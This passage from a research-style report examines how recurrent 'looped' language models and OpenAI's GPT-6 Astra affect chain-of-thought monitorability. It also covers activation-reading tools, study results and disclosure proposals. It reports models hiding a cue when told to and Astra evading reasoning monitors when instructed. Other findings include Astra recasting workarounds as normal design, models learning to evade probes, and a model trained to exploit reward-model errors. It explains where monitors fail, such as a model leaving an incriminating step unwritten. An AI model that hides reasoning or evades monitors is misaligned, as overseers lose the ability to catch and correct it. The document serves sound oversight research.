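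To calculate the monitorability score for a question, let a be the model's success rate with the cue and b its success rate without it. At least (a − b)/a of the successes with the cue must be due to the cue. If the monitor flags a share f of those successes, the score is

min(f / [(a − b)/a], 1)

Suppose a model succeeds in one of four runs without the cue and in all four with it. Then at least 75% of the successes with the cue are due to the cue. If the monitor flags two of the four runs with the cue, the score is 0.50/0.75, or 67%.

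The score fell on three sets as the number of loops rose. The table shows the results for the smaller Ouro model when prompted not to mention the cue.

| Questions | Score, 4 loops (%) | Score, 8 loops (%) | Success rate, 4 loops (%) | Success rate, 8 loops (%) | Tokens, 4 loops | Tokens, 8 loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 77.9 | 41.8 | 54.0 | 49.0 | 10,276 | 10,592 |
| Science | 40.8 | 23.6 | 52.4 | 59.3 | 7,082 | 7,432 |
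| Engineering | 54.4 | 43.6 | 64.2 | 56.7 | 7,693 | 8,033 |

The model wrote slightly more with eight loops, so shorter reasoning cannot explain the decline. Across all 32 combinations of model, question set and stress test, Han Wang and colleagues found no significant correlation between changes in monitorability and changes in success rate (−0.13) or length (0.25). But with only 32 combinations, a correlation would have to be about 0.35 to be significant, so moderate effects remain possible.

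In one logic puzzle, the model had to match five students with book chapters. With four loops, its chain of thought contained 22 passages referring to the user's guess. With six loops it contained six, and with eight it contained none, although the model still gave the guessed answer. The extra loops may have made the model better at following the instruction to hide the cue, or they may have helped it solve the puzzle without the guess. Scores on the other five sets did not fall consistently, and the logic set has only 50 questions.

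### Comparing looped and ordinary models

A second experiment by Han Wang and colleagues found no general disadvantage for looped models. They compared Nanbeige4.2-3B, which runs its 22 layers twice, with six ordinary models of similar size or depth. When the prompt told the models not to mention the cue, Nanbeige averaged 78.8%, and the others ranged from 66.2% to 79.3%. Without that instruction, Nanbeige scored 81.4%, higher than all six. The models also differ in training data and abilities, which could hide an effect of looping.

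The two results are consistent if the difficulty of monitoring a model depends on its total depth, not on whether its layers repeat. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* makes this argument, pointing out that a model with 32 layers run twice is not inherently harder to monitor than a model with 64 layers run once. Nanbeige has an effective depth of only 44 layers, and some of the ordinary models were chosen to match it. Doubling the loops in the larger Ouro model raised its effective depth from 192 to 384 layers.

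Han Wang and colleagues also cite a September 2026 forum experiment by Nick Kuhn, evhu and Alek Westover. According to its title, deep recurrent models are less robustly monitorable through their chain of thought than ordinary models in one setting. Wang and colleagues describe it as a study of looping through post-training. This could explain why its conclusion is less reassuring than the Nanbeige comparison, since post-training can teach a model to do in its loops what it would otherwise write down, while adding loops at test time cannot. A result from one setting does not show how common the effect is.

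Depth is only one influence on how much a chain of thought reveals. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that models can do more without written reasoning when their base model has lower perplexity, meaning it predicts text better. Some architectural changes have the same effect. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) compiles further evidence for the link with perplexity. OpenAI acknowledges that reasoning ability without text is an imperfect proxy for monitorability, but expects its models to become harder to monitor as they improve. The UK's AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that, in its own testing, several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. Reading activations may therefore become more useful even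 for models that reason in words.

### Turning activations into text

A natural language autoencoder describes an activation in open-ended text, whereas a probe tests only for properties its designer chose in advance. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues built such systems at Anthropic from two modified copies of the model they wanted to study.

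The first copy, the verbalizer, receives an activation h in place of one word's embedding and writes a description z of it, sampling each word at a temperature of 1. The second copy, the reconstructor, has only the layers up to the one that h came from, and it reads z and produces a vector ĥ. The two are trained to minimise the average squared error, ‖h − ĥ‖². The reconstructor can learn from this error directly, while the verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, which makes a description more probable if it leads to a more accurate reconstruction.

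The researchers measure success by the fraction of variance explained,

1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the average activation. If always guessing h̄ gives an error of 1.0 and the reconstructor's error is 0.3, the fraction explained is 0.7. The finished systems scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

This objective doesn't require the description to be readable or true. The two copies could develop a private code, and some early runs produced garbled text while reconstruction kept improving. To prevent this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both copies on text summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. They then tested the finished descriptions for hidden codes by paraphrasing the text, shuffling its points or translating it into French. These changes made reconstruction only slightly worse, so most of the information was in the text's ordinary meaning.

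Readable descriptions can still be false. One quoted "Wearing my white jacket", a phrase that was not in the text the model had processed. False claims about the input stayed about as common throughout training, even as reconstruction improved. Deleting a true claim usually harmed reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to use as a check on individual claims. The verbalizer is a full language model, so it can also add plausible inferences that the activation does not contain. Claims about a model's thinking are even harder to check, because there is no original text to compare them with. The researchers trust broad themes more than details, especially themes that recur across several tokens, and look for confirmation by other methods.

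### What the audits found

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes using the method on the company's own models. In a test of whether Claude Opus 4.6 would take destructive actions while coding, the method's descriptions suggested that the model suspected it was being tested in 16% of transcripts, though it never wrote that it did. The figure was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, and below 1% in ordinary use of claude.ai.

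Nobody can check these figures against the model's true beliefs. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues instead changed how likely the model was to suspect a test, for example by making the prompts more realistic, and the measured suspicion generally moved in the expected direction. The absolute rates mean less, because a transcript counted as showing suspicion if the description of any of 50 randomly chosen tokens mentioned it. On a test of whether the model would blackmail an engineer, this method found suspicion less often than the model expressed it in writing, apparently because the 50 tokens often missed the relevant passage.

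In another experiment, an AI agent had to find the hidden motive of a model trained to exploit known errors in reward models. Without access to the model's training data, the agent succeeded 12 to 15% of the time with a natural language autoencoder and less than 3% of the time without one. The autoencoder's verbalizer started as a copy of the misaligned model, so its weights already contained knowledge of the motive. Some of its descriptions may have come from that knowledge and not from the activations.

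An overseer can also use the descriptions to steer the model. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to end a couplet with "rabbit", the researchers changed the description to refer to a mouse. They ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two vectors to the model's activation. This changed the rhyme as intended about half the time. An overseer of a latent model would need this kind of intervention, although these experiments used models that reason in text.

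### A sampled bottleneck outside the reasoning

The text between the verbalizer and the reconstructor is a stochastic discrete bottleneck, because each word is sampled from a finite vocabulary. But this bottleneck is outside the model's own reasoning, which continues from the original activation h whatever the description contains. Ten samples from the verbalizer all describe the same thought, so they give an overseer no alternative trajectories. Likewise, the probability of a description measures how likely the verbalizer was to write it, not how likely the model was to have the thought.

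A developer could move the bottleneck inside the model by feeding it the reconstruction ĥ in place of h. The model would lose the 20 to 40% of the variance that the description does not capture, and a false description could cause errors in its reasoning. Under Redwood Research's rule for opaque serial depth, the description would not count as an interpretable step, because its words would only encode an activation.

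Another obstacle is the amount of text the verbalizer has to generate. It writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so describing Coconut's six latent thoughts would take about 3,000 tokens, roughly a hundred times as many as GPT-2 needs to write out a grade-school solution. Anthropic considers the method impractical for large-scale monitoring during training. An overseer could describe only a few selected thoughts, but might miss the important one, as happened in the blackmail test.

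### Reading one trajectory and comparing several

One clear advantage of reading activations over best-of-N and step scoring is that it can reveal something other than whether a trajectory is likely to succeed. A probe can learn to detect reliance on a leaked answer, and a natural language autoencoder can reveal a possible problem that nobody thought to test for. Both work on a single trajectory, so they can be used on deterministic models such as CODI.

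Sampling gives an overseer other trajectories to use when the first is unacceptable. It also provides behavioural evidence that no verbalizer could have invented. If 90 of 100 rollouts from a latent thought fail, that is strong evidence against the thought. Majority voting does not require access to the model's activations. Unlike a step score for written reasoning, a probe's score does not give a reviewer a particular line to check.

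A probe and a best-of-N scorer could work together in a latent model that samples its thoughts. Suppose 10 of 100 trajectories rely on a leaked answer, and a probe flags eight of them along with nine of the other 90. Discarding the flagged trajectories leaves 83, two of which rely on the leak, and the scorer could then choose among them. A deterministic model produces only one trajectory for each prompt, so if the probe flagged it, the overseer could only block the answer.

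As with latent reward models, stronger selection could undermine this combination by favouring trajectories that the probe misses. Ferreira and colleagues cite studies in which models learned to evade monitors of both their text and their activations, and leave open whether probes on latent reasoning would still work after reinforcement learning.

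## Deployed systems: recurrent depth in OpenAI's Astra

Nearly all the models discussed so far are research systems, and most are small. On September 1, 2026, *The Information* reported that OpenAI had built recurrent depth into GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI released Astra two days later as the most capable model it had broadly deployed. Astra still writes a chain of thought, and OpenAI's monitors still read it. The issue is how much an overseer loses when a model that reasons in words can also do more reasoning between words.

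### The report and the depth figure

*The Information*'s report that Astra uses recurrence is credible but unconfirmed. It relied on an anonymous source with knowledge of Astra's development. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) explains that recurrence is commercially appealing because it gets more performance out of a smaller, cheaper model. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, responded that the depth of Astra's computation between written tokens "is within a factor of two of GPT-4", a model from 2023. He did not deny that Astra uses recurrence, and OpenAI pointed to the same statement when Hashim's publication asked for more detail.

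If Pachocki's figure is right, Astra is not unusually deep. It came out about three and a half years after GPT-4, long enough for a conventional model's depth to double at the pace Redwood Research estimates. Looped models differ more from conventional ones in how quickly their depth could grow, because a developer can add depth without making the model bigger, though this requires more computation per token.

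The figure is also hard to interpret because OpenAI has never published GPT-4's architecture. A ratio is less sensitive to the counting method than a raw depth is, but only if OpenAI counted depth the same way for both models.

### Shorter chains of thought with less evidence in them

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared with earlier models. OpenAI used its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, as the monitor and asked it questions about what Astra had done, such as whether a hint had influenced an answer. Some monitors saw only the chain of thought, some saw only actions and outputs, and some saw everything. The score depends both on how often the monitor detects a behavior that occurred and on how often it correctly reports that the behavior did not occur.

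Monitors that read only the chain of thought did worse on Astra than on Sol at most reasoning lengths, though the gap narrowed as the chains got longer. Most of the gap came from Astra writing shorter chains that left out or weakened the evidence the monitors needed, and sometimes writing almost nothing.

A smaller part of the gap remained when OpenAI compared chains of equal length. On one set of health questions, a change the testers introduced shifted Astra's answers, but the chain of thought gave a seemingly unrelated reason. On programming tasks designed to be impossible, Astra often described a workaround as normal modular design, while Sol more openly called it a way around the constraint. OpenAI does not regard this wording as proof of deliberate concealment. Whether or not the wording is deliberate, a step scorer reading Astra's text would find fewer problems to flag.

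Monitors that saw only actions did better on Astra than on Sol. OpenAI considers this a real improvement in two sets of tests, where Astra's final answers more often acknowledged what had influenced them. It attributes some of the other gains to quirks of the tests. Monitors with access to everything still did worse on Astra at most lengths.

OpenAI and the UK's AI Security Institute also measured two abilities that could make a chain of thought less informative. The first, controllability, is how well a model follows instructions about its own reasoning, such as writing it in lowercase. A model that can do this might also be able to keep incriminating material out of its reasoning. The second is solving problems without written reasoning. The institute expresses this ability as a time horizon, roughly how long people take on the mathematics problems that the model solves half the time.

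| Measure | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controllability, OpenAI's test, chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens | 1.7% | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Controllability, AI Security Institute's test | not given | 48% | 93% |
| Time horizon without written reasoning | not given | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |

The time horizon grew 8.6-fold in one generation, although the institute warns that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training. When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade monitoring, it sometimes succeeded, mostly against monitors that read only its chain of thought. It could not hide reasoning that a task required it to write out.

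That last result is reassuring about hidden codes, but it limits misbehaviour less than it may seem to. A model can use its chain of thought for the innocent parts of a task, such as working out how a program is organised, and leave only the short incriminating step unwritten. What matters then is whether the model can do that one step without writing it down, and Astra can do much harder steps this way than Sol could.

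### Best-of-N and step scoring on a looped model

Because a looped model still samples the tokens it writes, an overseer with access to Astra's chain of thought can use best-of-N, step scoring and tree search in the usual way. However, how much these tools reveal may change. The rest of this argument is an inference from how looped models work and from the system card's results. OpenAI has not measured it.

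A process reward model can score only the steps that a model writes. If a model wrote only its answer, the scorer would have no more information than an outcome reward model. Astra's chains of thought are sometimes nearly empty, even on tasks where OpenAI wants to know the model's reasons. The AI Security Institute also found Astra's reasoning more compressed than that of earlier models, with more unclear phrases. A scorer trained on solutions in full sentences might score such text inaccurately.

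Agreement between samples may also become weaker evidence. Randomness enters a looped model only when it draws a token, so its computation between tokens is the same on every run with the same preceding tokens. Suppose a model works out an answer internally and gives it a probability of 0.98. Eight samples will then all give that answer 85% of the time, whether it is right or wrong. Agreement between eight long written solutions is better evidence, because each solution involved many random draws that could have changed the reasoning.

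Filtering would also remove fewer bad trajectories. Suppose five in every hundred trajectories cheat on a test. If four of the five mention it in writing, discarding those four leaves one cheating trajectory among 96, or about 1%. If only two mention it, three remain among 98, or about 3%. If an overseer then applies best-of-N to the remaining trajectories, using a scorer that rewards passing the test, it could often pick one of those three.

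When an agent uses tools, an overseer can also score the sequence of actions it takes. OpenAI's production monitor for Astra reads both the actions and the chain of thought. Actions are most useful when the harm is obvious, such as deleting files. The system card gives deliberate underperformance as a case where actions are not enough, because a poor result could equally come from a lack of ability.

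### Whether recurrence caused the decline

OpenAI wrote in September that it was "quite confident" architectural changes did not account for the difference in controllability. The system card's section on monitorability does not describe those changes. OpenAI was also fairly confident that it had not put significant direct pressure on the chain of thought by grading it. Tomek Korbak, then a researcher at the company, publicly made a broader claim, attributing the whole drop in monitorability to a jump in intelligence rather than to architecture.

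On November 10, OpenAI published a study of how pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and model-generated data affect the same two abilities. The study linked reasoning without a chain of thought to better text prediction and some architectural changes. It also found that reinforcement learning and model-generated data can increase controllability. Pachocki was a senior author of the study.

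The November findings weaken the broader claim, but they do not contradict the system card, whose statement about architecture was limited to controllability. Architecture can affect how much reasoning a model does without writing, and a model that writes less gives a monitor less to read. The system card says that the rise in controllability was correlated with the rise in reasoning without text. Recurrence could therefore have reduced monitorability even if it had no direct effect on controllability.

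In March, OpenAI described its models' reasoning as generally interpretable and easy to monitor. At that time, more reinforcement learning had made its models less able to control their chains of thought. Astra became more able to control its chain of thought during reinforcement learning, and OpenAI was still investigating why when it released the model. The November result is consistent with this increase but does not by itself explain the reversal.

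The size of the change also suggests more than one cause. If Astra's depth is at most twice GPT-4's, added depth alone probably doesn't explain a time horizon 8.6 times Sol's, unless a modest increase in depth greatly increases ability. Better training could have taught the model to use its layers more fully. draganover argues that looping can add to the effect of better text prediction.

*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that some properties that support monitoring are weakening faster than the AI Security Institute had expected in the frontier models it tests. A general decline would be hard to attribute to one company's architecture, but the report doesn't show how much of Astra's decline would have happened without recurrence. Measuring that would require comparing two models with the same training and similar overall ability, only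 one of them looped. Academic tests of looped models have so far given mixed results, and OpenAI is better placed than anyone outside the company to run the comparison at Astra's scale.

### The case for keeping reasoning in text

Korbak and colleagues set out the main policy argument for readable reasoning in 2025, more than a year before Astra. The group, which included Pachocki, came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere. They described the chain of thought as a valuable but fragile opportunity for oversight. They advised developers to evaluate monitorability, report the results, and consider how their decisions would affect it.

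Under this advice, developers should weigh monitorability against other goals, but they may still use recurrence. OpenAI followed the advice on reporting closely, since its own system card for Astra provides the most detailed evidence that the model is harder to monitor. Outsiders cannot tell whether the company gave monitorability much weight when it chose the architecture.

Hashim describes a firmer view among some safety researchers, that no company should trade any monitorability for performance, because the first such trade breaks a norm that protects everyone. Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher, said that the report, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Marcus (2026), in *Red Alert*, called the technique a red line, and Winter (2026), in *Suspicious Minds*, argues on grounds of accountability that advances in capability must not reduce scrutiny.

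Competition is the strongest argument for a strict rule. If looping makes models cheaper to run and one company adopts it, others will feel pressure to follow, and each may then add a little more looping. A ban on all recurrence is easy to state and would prevent this from starting. But it would also ban a shallow looped model while allowing a deeper conventional one that may be able to do more hidden reasoning. And if better text prediction also weakens oversight, banning looping would only slow the decline.

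### The case for limited recurrence

OpenAI holds that a developer can use recurrence if it keeps the depth low and continues to measure monitorability. Pachocki's comparison with GPT-4 is an argument of this kind. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Pachocki has also warned against a race into unmonitorability. In the system card, OpenAI says it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit" unless it finds new ways to show that a model's alignment carries over to new situations, but it doesn't specify the limit.

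OpenAI also argues for releasing Astra despite the decline. It regards alignment as the main protection and monitoring as an additional one. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. This result would be more reassuring if the two models were equally monitorable, because a monitor could raise fewer flags either when a model misbehaves less or when it reveals less. OpenAI also relies on some tests that check what a model did, which avoid this problem.

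People who thought the alarm was overdone had good reasons. Astra writes out its reasoning, and if it is twice as deep as GPT-4, it would still be much closer to an ordinary model than to one that thinks mainly in vectors. If total depth is what matters, repeating layers is in itself no worse than adding new ones. Hashim describes the reported change as a very small but potentially significant step towards neuralese.

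This answers the claim that Astra had abandoned readable reasoning, but not the concern about monitorability. Two days after the first report, OpenAI's tests showed a substantial decline in monitorability, the cause of which is still uncertain. Critics were right that Astra is harder to oversee through its text, but probably wrong to treat its architecture as sufficient proof of a disaster.

### Disclosure and outside checks

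Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026), published a week after Astra's release, sets out what companies should disclose so that others can debate, with evidence, how much recurrence is acceptable. It is not meant to settle that question.

Redwood wants companies to publish the approximate opaque serial depth of their strongest models and have an independent evaluator confirm it. The evaluator would not need to see the architecture. Interviews with employees, plus a way for them to report false statements, might be enough. Ideally, companies would express the depth as a multiple of an open model's depth, calculated the same way. Pachocki's figure is also a multiple, but of GPT-4's depth, which nobody outside OpenAI can calculate.

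The reports would cover every general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier, including research prototypes. Redwood Research includes prototypes because a company can drop an architecture more easily before it has built products on it.

The proposal also offers a way to detect hidden reasoning without measuring depth. Evaluators would measure how much a new method improves a model's performance overall and how much it improves performance without a chain of thought, then compare the two gains. Suppose that, in past models, a gain of five points overall usually came with a gain of five points without a chain of thought. If a new architecture adds five points overall but twelve without a chain of thought, the extra seven points would be evidence that the method favours hidden reasoning. For Astra, this test could help separate the effect of new methods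 from that of general progress, but it would not isolate the effect of recurrence if OpenAI changed several things at once.

Redwood also proposes stress tests, about every six months, in which evaluators try to get a model to carry out a harmful side task without a monitor noticing. The evaluators would start with simple prompts and then fine-tune the model, partly because it might otherwise hide its ability. Outside experts would see the unredacted results and run their own experiments. Companies would also publish a policy stating which architectures they consider risky and what evidence would persuade them that one is safe.

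These measures would require companies to give up some secrecy, and depth is an incomplete measure. Redwood notes that models could exchange internal activations with each other while adding very little depth. It therefore proposes that companies disclose whether their agents communicate or store memories in vectors. An overseer who relies on sampling could score every message an agent writes and still miss what it passes to other agents as vectors.

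Some outside checking has begun. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring systems from inside the company. The programme includes a secure site and discussions with employees, which are close to what Redwood thinks an evaluator would need to verify a depth figure. But its stated purpose is broader, and it does not commit OpenAI to publishing such a figure. Under the EU's code of practice, as Constantin notes, the reporting that the 2025 paper asked for is filed with the AI Office, so a regulator may learn things that the public does not.

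draganover asks for a simpler disclosure, that every frontier developer publish how its models' ability to work without written reasoning changes as they get better at predicting text. OpenAI has already done so.

### What cannot be checked from outside

Without access to the architecture, outsiders cannot confirm that Astra is looped. If it is, they don't know how many layers repeat, how many times, or whether the number of repetitions depends on the question's difficulty. Pachocki's figure could describe a fixed depth, an average or a maximum. Outsiders also can't tell whether OpenAI introduced the loops during pretraining or later, which may affect how much the model learns to use them instead of text.

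Testing the finished model only partly makes up for this. OpenAI has no plans to let customers turn Astra's reasoning off, so outsiders cannot repeat the time-horizon measurement on the public version. They may not get a complete record of its reasoning either. According to the system card, up to 80% of reasoning summaries were missing from long runs in the AI Security Institute's tests of simulated cyberattacks. Apollo Research tested Astra for three days before release and could see the chain of thought on two of those days. It had to compare Astra with GPT-5.5 because it had no access to Sol's chain of thought. An outside overseer would often have no reasoning steps from Astra to score with a process reward model.

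Pachocki's September statement does not cover GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released later. No frontier developer is publicly known to have deployed a model that reasons mainly in vectors, but developers may not disclose such a model. The public learned of Astra's reported recurrence from an anonymous source, not from OpenAI, and a company could test a much deeper model internally without announcing it.
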